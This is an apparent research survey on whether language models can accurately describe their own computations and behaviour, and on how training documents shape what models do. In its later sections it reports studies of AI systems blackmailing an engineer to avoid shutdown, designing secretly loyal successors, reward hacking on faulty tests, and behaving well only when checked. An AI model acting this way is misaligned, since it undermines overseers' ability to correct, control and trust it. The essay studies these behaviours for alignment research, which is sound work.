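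Two further results from the study address the objection about agreeableness. If vectors worked by pushing the model along a single line towards "yes", reversing a successful push should move it towards "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between them, first in one direction and then in the other. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, the model detected the injection in both directions. The features that most strongly promoted "yes" also had no real effect on detection.

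Training seems to build this mechanism as well as restrain it. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to tell the difference appeared when the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies, and imitating good replies was not enough to produce it.

A circuit that adds up signs of disturbance and then allows a "yes" answer is more elaborate than a simple alarm triggered by large activations. It still might not meet the second-order condition, because the features could respond to irregularity without representing it as a fact about the model's own processing. No one has shown that the introspection document works through these gates. Researchers could test this by measuring the gates in Gemma with the introspection document in the prompt, then with the gardening text.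 If only the introspection document weakened the gates, even without an injection, that would favour the view that it permits the model to say "yes" over the view that it helps the model understand its own states.

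## Can training tie a model's explanations to its mechanisms?

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct read the introspection document, but its weights didn't change. Training changes the weights, so it could in principle supply a record of the model's own activations, which ordinary training lacks according to the narration view. Researchers can produce such a record by running experiments on a model, and then fine-tune the model to state the results.

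### Features, swaps and hints

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to answer three kinds of question about their own computations. One kind is about what an internal feature responds to. If a feature becomes active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". The researchers took features of Llama-3.1-8B from Neuronpedia, which provides an automatically generated label for each. They put a feature's pattern of activation into the model's input in place of a word, asked what it encoded, and trained the model to reply with the label.

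Other questions are about swaps like Sandoval's. While a model processes "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy. The model then learns to predict the result from the text, the replacement activations and where they were inserted.

The researchers planted hints in multiple-choice questions, as Chen, Benton and colleagues had, to find out which words in a prompt mattered. They trained the model to say how its answer would change without the hint. For Qwen3-8B, the hint was "The answer is B" or another letter. Llama's hint gave the answer to "the previous, unrelated question", and this still changed its answers on about 37 per cent of the test questions.

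The hint task used 12,642 training examples, and the swap task for Llama used more than 13,000. For the features, 1,024 examples per layer, about 32,000 in all, brought Llama to between 71 and 89 per cent of its final scores, depending on the measure. With the same amount of data, Qwen reached only 24 to 66 per cent of its own final scores for explaining Llama.

The table compares a trained copy of the model under test with a different model trained on the same examples. A separate language model scores each feature description by how closely it matches the label. In the other tasks, the explainer must identify both whether the answer changes and what the new answer is.

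| What the explainer describes | Model under test | Copy of that model, trained | Other model, trained | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Llama | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Result of a swap | Llama | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Result of a swap | Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Effect of a hint | Llama | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |
| Effect of a hint | Qwen | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Training made a large difference in every task. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, but the answer actually changed in 67 per cent. Llama did not just memorise the labels, since copying the label of the most similar feature in the training set scores only 58.5.

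The labels are unreliable, though. Belinda Li and colleagues checked 100 descriptions that had scored zero and attributed only about 27 per cent of them to the explainer's mistakes, compared with 43.5 per cent to poor labels. One feature responds to phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but its label mentions technical terms for computational processes. The trained model correctly described the feature as marking comparisons and contrasts. Label errors can also raise a score if the model has learned to reproduce them.

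### A close relative as the outsider

Belinda Li and colleagues attribute the copy's advantage to privileged access. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that it follows from how the models are built. An activation from Llama is already in the form that Llama's layers use, whereas Qwen must first learn to translate it. Similarly, a woman can read her own shorthand more easily than a stranger can, without any special knowledge of her own mind.

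These explanations differ in what they predict when the outsider is very similar to the model under test. If the advantage comes from being that model, even a close relative should do worse. If it comes from using the same internal code, a close relative should do about as well, and explainers should get worse as their code diverges. The feature experiment included several relatives of Llama-3.1-8B:

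| Explainer | Similarity of its activations to Llama-3.1-8B's | Score on features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after alignment | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

(The last column tests descriptions of complete activations from ordinary text. It measures how well each description predicts where the pattern will be active, on a scale where 100 is perfect.)

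The close relative, Llama-3-8B, explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained by a lighter method did slightly better than either on whole activations, at 50.6, but that comparison mixes a difference in training method with a difference in model. Among the other explainers, scores on whole activations fell steadily as similarity to Llama-3.1-8B decreased. The 70-billion-weight Llama needed an extra component to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. Aligning this component with the larger model's activations in advance, instead of starting it from random numbers, raised the larger model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. In tests on Google's Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-tuned version explained the base version much better than the base version explained itself, by 57.1 to 43.5.

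All this favours Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's explanation, and Belinda Li and colleagues themselves conclude that similar activations predict good explanations. The remaining dispute is largely over what to call the advantage. A developer choosing an explainer can sensibly start with a copy of the model, as most methods of this type do, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. The finding that a related model did equally well matters for the question of self-knowledge.

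A defender of privileged access could reply that Llama-3-8B is too similar to the model it describes to count as an outsider. But the "self" explainer isn't quite that model either, because fine-tuning changes the explainer and not the model it describes. Both explainers are therefore closely related to the model they describe.

The shared code explains less about the other two tasks. In the hint task, the explainer receives only text, so it has no activations to translate, yet Qwen beat Llama by 25 points at explaining Qwen. Self-simulation is a more likely explanation, because the question is in the prompt and Qwen can work out how it would answer without the hint. Even in the swap task, the replacement activations contributed little. Without them, Qwen's score for explaining itself fell from 64.0 to 59.9, still above the 54.1 that Llama achieved with them. So Qwen's advantage there came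 mostly from predicting its own answers, not from reading its activations. Neither task included a close relative of Qwen, so the results don't show whether the advantage is specific to Qwen or shared by its model family.

### Macbeth chooses a flat

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked whether models can report what drives their choices. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat or Thor buying a refrigerator. For each character, they drew five random preference weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as floor area or ceiling height. (These have nothing to do with the network's weights.) The character always chose the option with the higher score:

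score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

Here each *w* is the preference weight for an attribute, and each *x* is the option's value on that attribute, adjusted to a common scale. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. The weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and knowing what buyers usually like would not help.

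The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the preference weights that best fit those choices. These measured weights closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked. The researchers also asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They asked this in separate conversations, so the models could not infer the answer by rereading their choices.

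The table gives the correlation between stated and measured preference weights.

| Characters and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original characters, model without any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Original characters, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original characters, after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
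| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Training on reports took only 50 examples, each giving one character's correct preference weights, and the researchers tested the models on the other 50 characters. The new characters in the last two rows had no assigned preferences, so the models relied on their own ideas about, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The improvement therefore extended to preferences that the researchers had not assigned. The best correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in human studies was about 0.80.

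The simplest version of the narration view can't explain these results. A model that only repeated common reasons for buying a flat would have done no better on random preferences than the models without fine-tuning. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have made it more likely to write that Macbeth dislikes high ones. The report would then be accurate without the model consulting whatever produces its choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate reports often can't establish introspection, and calls for evidence from inside the model that the behaviour and the report share a cause.

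Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out that anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate its preference weights, which is how the researchers measured them. On this account, the model has privileged access only compared with an observer who sees a single conversation. For the new characters, even this advantage is uncertain, because another model might guess Jean Valjean's taste in cereal just as well. Still, asking the model once takes less work than collecting 50 choices, provided that someone has checked its reports on similar cases.

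### Reading an activation directly

A report learned in training can still become outdated if the model changes. Feeding a model its own activations avoids this, because the activations come from a particular computation. Researchers can insert an activation in place of a word and ask the model what the "word" means. Without training, this works badly. The activation must be inserted at the right strength, which varies from one activation to the next. At the wrong strength, the model still writes fluent definitions, but they have little to do with the activation.

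Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, trained a small adapter to convert activations into a form the model can read, without changing the model itself. The simplest version multiplies the activation by a single number and adds a fixed list of numbers:

adapted activation = *α* × activation + *b*

For an eight-billion-weight Llama, that means learning only 4,097 numbers. One feature in this model responds to code that handles events such as mouse clicks. Without an adapter, the model described the feature as a small hill, an alarm or a formal meeting, depending on the strength. With a slightly larger adapter, it wrote "Event listener and callback function definitions in code". To score a description, the researchers had a model write texts that fitted it and counted how many activated the feature. The adapter's description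 scored 100 per cent, while the label from the training data, which mentioned only completing a code snippet, scored 2 per cent.

Pepper and colleagues chose that example for its clarity, but the pattern held more widely. On a 70-billion-weight Llama, descriptions produced with an adapter scored 69.7 per cent on average, compared with 50.0 per cent for the original labels and 60.4 per cent for the labels with several paraphrases. They suggest that the adapter can score higher than its training labels because it learns from thousands of them, so the errors in individual labels partly cancel out.

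About 85 per cent of the improvement in training came from *b*, which is the same for every activation and so carries no information about the model's current state. But *b* seems mainly to set the form of the answer. When the researchers supplied only *b*, the model wrote generic descriptions. When they trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, the model wrote in capitals but still described the particular activation accurately. With a larger adapter, trained on activations from prompts about Wikipedia topics, the model identified 93.7 per cent of new topics at the first attempt, up from 1.3 per cent without training.

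The most interesting test concerns steps that a model never writes down. Llama can complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. The researchers selected 500 such questions that Llama answered correctly and had it describe its activations at every layer and every word. The unspoken name appeared at least once for 91.0 per cent of the questions with the adapter, compared with 56.4 per cent without it. Counting a single appearance is a generous standard, because among questions where both methods succeeded, only about 4 per cent of the adapter's descriptions contained the name. Someone who did not already know to look for Plato might overlook him.

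On the access view, these descriptions are better evidence of self-knowledge than anything a model repeats from a system card, because they change with the activation. But the researchers choose which activation the model reads, and simple classifiers trained on the same activations found the unspoken name for 85.6 per cent of the questions. An outsider with access to the activations can therefore do nearly as well. The model's advantage is mostly convenience, because it can describe a concept in its own words instead of choosing from a fixed list.

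### When a description repeats the prompt

A description can also look like a reading of the model's computation when it only reflects the prompt. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined two earlier methods of turning activations into words. In its tests, one model processed a text that mentioned a country or an athlete, and a second model used the first model's activations to answer a factual question, such as what the country's currency was or which sport the athlete played.

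The researchers gave the second model the original text instead of the activations. With Llama, the text alone matched the better of the two methods, with both averaging 64 per cent. With Mistral's Ministral model, the text did better, by 68 per cent to 61. These tests therefore can't show that a description reveals anything beyond the prompt.

The activations often contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt. Millicent Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to recover text from activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the recovered text. It named the right currency 82 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the method that read the activations directly. In another experiment, they looked in the descriptions for facts that the model being described would have added from its own knowledge. They found that the descriptions instead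 reflected the knowledge of the model that wrote them.

That mistake would be very hard to notice in self-interpretation, because the same model produces the activation and describes it, using the same knowledge for both. In the Plato example, the researchers kept only questions for which Llama could name the author when asked, so a trace of the words "the author of the novel The Republic" might be enough for Llama to supply "Plato" while describing the activation. To show that Llama identified Plato as a step toward answering "Athens", someone would have to replace the supposed pattern for Plato with the pattern for another author and see whether Llama named a different city.

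The feature descriptions are less open to this objection because they start from a pattern that no prompt produced. But a feature is a lasting property of the network, so describing it correctly does not explain why the model gave any particular answer.

### Training a model to notice an injection

Models can also learn to detect injected concepts, which they do unreliably without training. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights on 40 concepts, each injected only at the last token of the prompt. The model learned to reply that it detected a thought about the concept, or that it detected none if nothing had been injected. Before training, it detected and named the concept in 1 of 240 trials. Afterwards, it correctly named 17 of 20 new concepts at the weakest injection strength and 11 at the strongest, where it often got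 stuck repeating "I detect". It raised no false alarms in 60 control trials, compared with four before training.

A general bias towards answering "yes" could not produce the right names for concepts absent from the training. However, the training could have produced something close to the simple alarm that Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel imagine, with the injected vector supplying the last word of a fixed sentence. Fonseca Rivera accepts that the results don't show that the model represents its own state as such. The experiment also didn't test whether the skill carries over to states that arise without injection.

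### Agreement in either direction

All these studies train explanations on specific facts that researchers have collected. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Pres, Belinda Li, Ruis and colleagues, proposes something broader: developers should train models so that what they write about themselves agrees with what they do. Ordinary training scores each reply separately, so a model can claim that it never gives up a correct answer and then give one up in the next conversation without any penalty for the contradiction. The proposal adds a term that compares the two:

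training objective = ordinary objective + *λ* × agreement

Agreement is 0 when the description fits the behaviour and −1 when it doesn't, and *λ* sets how much agreement counts. A developer can often calculate agreement without knowing the right answer to either question, which makes it easy to apply at scale.

But the formula doesn't specify whether the model's explanation or its behaviour should change. Suppose a model says it never abandons correct answers to legal questions, but actually abandons 30 per cent of them under pressure. Training could teach it to report the 30 per cent rate, or to keep its correct answers. It could also make the model so noncommittal about law that it stops giving answers it could abandon.

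Pres and colleagues distinguish between changing a model's description of itself and changing its behaviour to fit that description, and regard both as legitimate aims. If a sycophantic model says it is not sycophantic, a developer can improve it by training it to match that claim. The claim's accuracy after training is not evidence of self-knowledge, however, because the claim was false when the model made it and became true only through training. The same process could also give a model a bad habit that it had wrongly attributed to itself.

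The noncommittal model is an example of what they call a degenerate solution. To guard against it, they suggest also rewarding helpful and specific replies, or limiting how far the model may drift from its original behaviour. They warn against relying on people to judge whether an explanation fits, since people are easily persuaded by plausible reasons. Training on such judgements would bring back the pressure that, according to the narration view, makes explanations misleading.

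A more serious worry is that a model under strong pressure to be consistent may develop a general representation of itself, including of when it is being tested. It could then match its behavior to its self-descriptions only when someone is checking. Pres and colleagues reply that deception becomes harder to sustain as the range of checks grows, and that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report its intentions. These replies are reassuring only if the checks cover situations that the model can't tell apart from ordinary use.

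Belinda Li's group left the model under test unchanged, and Pepper's group changed only the adapter, so neither could produce agreement between explanations and behaviour by altering the behaviour. But a user who talks to a fine-tuned explainer will want to know about that model, not the original it learned to describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that as training changed a model's behaviour, its explanations came to fit the new behaviour better than they fitted the training examples, although no example described the change. This would be expected if the explanations depend on the same processes as the behaviour. In principle, the behaviour could also have moved towards the explanations, so a developer would need to compare the model's behaviour before and after training to tell which happened.

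## Documents that change the model they describe

A description of a model can be accurate either because someone studied the model and wrote down what they found or because developers trained the model to fit the description. The wording may be identical in both cases.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose both lists include butter and the man has bought margarine. The detective has made a mistake and should correct his list, because it is meant to record what the man bought. The shopper has also made a mistake, but he can't fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine", because his list was meant to guide what he bought.

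A system card with measured error rates records what a model did, like the detective's list, while a behaviour specification sets out what it should do, like the shopping list. Grammar doesn't show which kind of statement a sentence is, since "Claude admits its mistakes" could be a finding or an aim. A model that repeats the sentence correctly may have learned nothing from its own conduct.

### A chatbot that answers in German

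Text about a model can change its behaviour even if it contains no examples of that behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, an early demonstration, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots with one habit each, such as answering in German (Pangolin) or answering incorrectly (Albatross). They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on descriptions of these habits, then asked it to answer questions as each chatbot. The prompts did not mention the habits, and the training included no examples of them.

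GPT-3 behaved as described in at most 6 per cent of cases when the training text repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times. It had scored 2 per cent before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. With 300 different paraphrases of each sentence, it reached 17 per cent. When the prompt gave only a clue, such as the chatbot's maker, so that a model had to combine two documents, the best score was 9 per cent. Models were much better at recalling a description than at acting on it.

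A reward can turn a weak tendency of this kind into a strong one. The researchers gave a LLaMA model with seven billion weights the same sort of descriptions, then asked it in English to review films as Pangolin and trained it with this reward:

reward = positivity of the review (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

After 500 training steps, the model wrote in German 88 per cent of the time. A second model, whose training text did not include the descriptions of Pangolin, never learned to earn the German bonus. The descriptions apparently made the first model try German often enough for the reward to take effect. Afterwards, the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so its behaviour no longer matched the descriptions that had led to it.

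### Growing up on stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied text about AI systems in general. They trained four models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on nearly the same data. They filtered most discussion of AI out of one model's data. For two others, they added synthetic documents that showed AI systems behaving either well or badly in difficult situations. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the data.

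In the test, each model read that it was an AI assistant and chose between two actions. In one question, the model could design its successor to follow the developer's specification or to be secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows the percentage of the time that the models chose the misaligned action before any training as assistants.

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
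|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9 | 6 |

With two options, random guessing gives 50 per cent, so the stories about bad behaviour only moved the model from just below chance to chance, and they had no effect on scenarios they did not cover. The stories about good behaviour had a large effect on both the scenarios they covered and those they did not. This effect persisted after all four models received the same training as assistants. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good stories then chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text.

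Tice and colleagues call the harmful version of this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment". Their best evidence for it is the filtered model's lower scores. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour fits the idea less well, because after the later training it did better than the model trained on ordinary web text. The models were also scored on choosing between two written options, which is close to predicting what an AI assistant in a story would do, so the scores may not reflect how they would behave on real tasks.

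### Claude and its constitution

Some developers deliberately train models on descriptions of the character they want. Anthropic sets out the values and conduct it intends for its model Claude in a document it calls Claude's constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company uses it. A language model writes large numbers of documents about the constitution, as well as stories in which an AI follows it. The researchers train a model on these texts in the same way as on ordinary web pages, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. Afterwards, they train the model on conversations and with reinforcement learning (training by reward).

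The researchers compared several ways of phrasing the documents. Some said that Anthropic wants Claude to have a certain trait, others that Claude prefers to act that way, and others that "Empirically, Claude tends to be like" this. Each kind taught the facts better than the same content rewritten as a conversation. The "empirically" version is worded as an observation about the model, but the developer trains the model on it to give it the trait.

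Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect on behaviour using fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on a large collection of constitution documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. According to the researchers, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. All of these results come from the company that developed the models.

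In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. A model can apparently associate good conduct with a named character and behave well less reliably when it plays a different one.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise the constitution without internalising it. Such a model would say that it doesn't blackmail people. At a measured blackmail rate of 19 per cent, that claim would correctly state its developer's intentions but describe its behaviour poorly.

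### When the words change and the conduct doesn't

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a large gap of this kind while studying reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this in training can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Earlier research had found that the misbehavior doesn't spread this way if the prompt during training says that hacking is acceptable. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether documents the model read beforehand would work as well as the prompt.

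Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, kept to this view in debates and approved of its own hacks. Next, the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass by cheating.

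Afterwards, the researchers scored the model's misconduct in other situations from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning worse misconduct. Although the documents had changed what the model said about hacking, training runs with them ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs with neither the documents nor the special prompt. With the prompt alone, models scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

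The documents alone raised the model's score on one misconduct test, so some of the harm came before the reinforcement learning. Other documents did work as planned. When Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, models that later learned to hack also took up those opinions. The researchers suggest that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one.

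*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, used documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack without demonstrating it. Training on these documents could make a model hack more or less, though the researchers present the work as preliminary. Jose and Stastny mention that Marks and colleagues used synthetic documents in 2025 to build a deliberately misaligned model for study.

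### Behaviour that comes before any description

In all these experiments, the description came first. Betley and colleagues (2025) reversed the order in *Tell Me About Yourself* by fine-tuning models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two lotteries, without any text that named it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that the models described themselves as "risk-seeking" when asked about their attitude to such choices. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, another model, fine-tuned on insecure code, could state that the code it wrote was insecure.

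No document described these models' new habit, so they can't have been reciting one. Their statements are closer to the detective's list, because the behaviour came before the description. However, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this ability unreliable in models that haven't been trained to describe themselves.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* holds that the result requires privileged access. It cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which adding a steering vector was enough to produce both the risky choices and the model's awareness of them. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found something similar. They produced accurate self-descriptions with a rank-1 adapter, the simplest kind of change that this method of fine-tuning can make to a table of weights:

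change in weights = one column of numbers × one row of numbers

A single steering vector then reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect on behaviour.

These findings also fit the more modest explanation for Macbeth's taste in ceilings: the same pattern could make both risky choices and the word "risky" more likely, without the model examining its choices or its activations. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the ability depends on the task and that different tasks use independent patterns, as we would expect if the ability came from many separate associations rather than one general faculty of self-inspection.

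### Training a model on its own record

A developer who wants a model to describe itself accurately could measure its behaviour and train it on the results. Blandfort and Pawar, whose other experiments found that models predict their own rates of behaviour no better than outsiders do, tried this on four models. They measured how far each model leans towards answering "yes". For example, a model might answer "yes" 80 per cent of the time when asked whether it enjoys parties, but answer "no" only 50 per cent of the time when asked whether it dislikes them. The 30-point difference is the model's "acquiescence gap" for that topic. Unlike most of the behaviour in the study, these gaps barely correlate between models, so general knowledge of AI systems is little help in predicting them.

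In each training example, the researchers gave a model several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct reply was the model's own measured rate of "yes" answers. The researchers then tested the model on 40 topics that were not in the training and measured its behaviour again. The first three columns of numbers are correlations.

| Model | Prediction and behaviour before training | Prediction and new behaviour after training | Prediction after training and old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
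|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

Training on records of their own behaviour made all four models better at predicting themselves, but it also changed the behaviour that the records described. To get an accurate record this way, a developer would need to reach a fixed point, where training a model on measurements of its behaviour leaves that behaviour unchanged. Gemma came close to a fixed point in one round.

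Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama, which changed most, partly describes the model it used to be. The correlations are better evidence of this pattern in Qwen, whose predictions matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour. Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour more closely. But a correlation stays the same when every gap shifts by the same amount, so Llama's predictions could still have been much too large or too small.

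The improvement was also limited mainly to demographic bias, where all four models' statements about themselves became more accurate. For three of them, part of the gain arose because training had made their behaviour more typical, and so easier to predict from other models' behaviour. Subtracting that effect leaves improvements in correlation of 0.07 to 0.29. Statements about exam accuracy and sycophancy did not consistently improve.

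Training on single replies was equally narrow. It raised Llama's accuracy in predicting features of its next reply from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation for its rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that the next reply takes shape in the activations of a single forward pass, so training only has to connect a report to information that is already there. They suggest that a rate across hundreds of situations is not present in any one pass, so training can only add a memorised fact about it.

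### Reciting research about earlier models

Models also train on published research about language models, and Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 is public. A later model asked how it adds might therefore say that it combines a rough estimate with a separately calculated last digit, instead of describing the schoolbook method. That could well be true, but the model would say it whether or not it added that way. An interpretability researcher might also find this explanation more convincing than the schoolbook one.

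Developers collect most of a model's training text before the model is finished, so the research it can recite from that text is about earlier models. On the documentary view, this is like a patient reading her mother's heart scan. If the condition runs in families, the scan is some evidence about the patient's heart, though weaker than her own scan would be. Similarly, a model would need a reason to think it resembles the model in a paper before treating the paper as evidence about itself.

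Berglund and colleagues showed how a model can learn which accounts of AI systems to repeat. In their fine-tuning data, two fictitious news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of each of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these chatbots, the data also included unattributed descriptions, each matching one outlet's version. When 75 per cent of these matched the same outlet, GPT-3 gave that outlet's version in 92 per cent of its answers about the other 20 chatbots. A model trained this way could repeat good research and ignore bad research without observing itself.

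Blandfort and Pawar suspect that a similar process explains why a model's descriptions of itself fit other models almost as well as they fit the model itself. They suggest that models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text, but they did not trace any answer to particular documents.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing models trained before the publication. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly because the initial training of both had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. To test directly for recital, researchers could take an open model trained before the publication of a paper on how models add. They would train one copy on the real paper and another on a version with a different but plausible mechanism, then trace how each copy adds. If the copies still added in the same way but each gave the explanation from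 its own paper, they would be reciting.

### Changing the model or the document

That test changes the document and tries to keep the behaviour fixed. The reverse test changes only the behaviour. For example, an airline's AI agent might pass angry customers to a human, as its documentation says, and report that it does so. A developer could train it on examples of handling these customers itself, without mentioning the documentation, and then ask it again what it does. An agent that was reciting the documentation would still say that it passes them on, while one whose answer depended on its own dispositions should change its answer.

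After Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to behave differently, its predictions about itself moved towards the new behaviour, although no example in that training asked for a prediction. This counts against the view that the model was only reciting what it had been trained to say about itself. It doesn't prove introspection, because the same training could have changed both the behaviour and the model's description of it, as may have happened in Betley's models.

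If the developer instead rewrote the documentation to say that the agent never passes customers to a human, the agent might start handling them alone, which would show that the document was affecting its behaviour. Or it might keep passing them on while claiming that it never does, which would show that it was reciting the document. If neither its behaviour nor its answer changed, both must depend on something other than the current text.

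Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used a careful version of this check in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They wanted to know how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained one copy of a model on documents saying that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents saying the reverse.

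The researchers needed two copies because documents about list comprehensions might make a model write more of them simply by mentioning them so often. Both copies read about both styles, so a difference between them has to come from who prefers which:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the other authority prefers them

The average gap was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to reward-hack. The gap also tended to grow over the course of reinforcement learning in an experimental run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The later version's honesty in a test about keeping a promise depended much more on which documents it had read. How strongly a document directs a model's behaviour therefore depends partly on the model's earlier training.

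Højmark and colleagues measured what the models did. Researchers could also use the same pairs of copies to study self-description by asking each copy which style it uses and comparing the answer with its code. Models with a small gap would be the most informative, because their behaviour would stay nearly the same while the documents changed.
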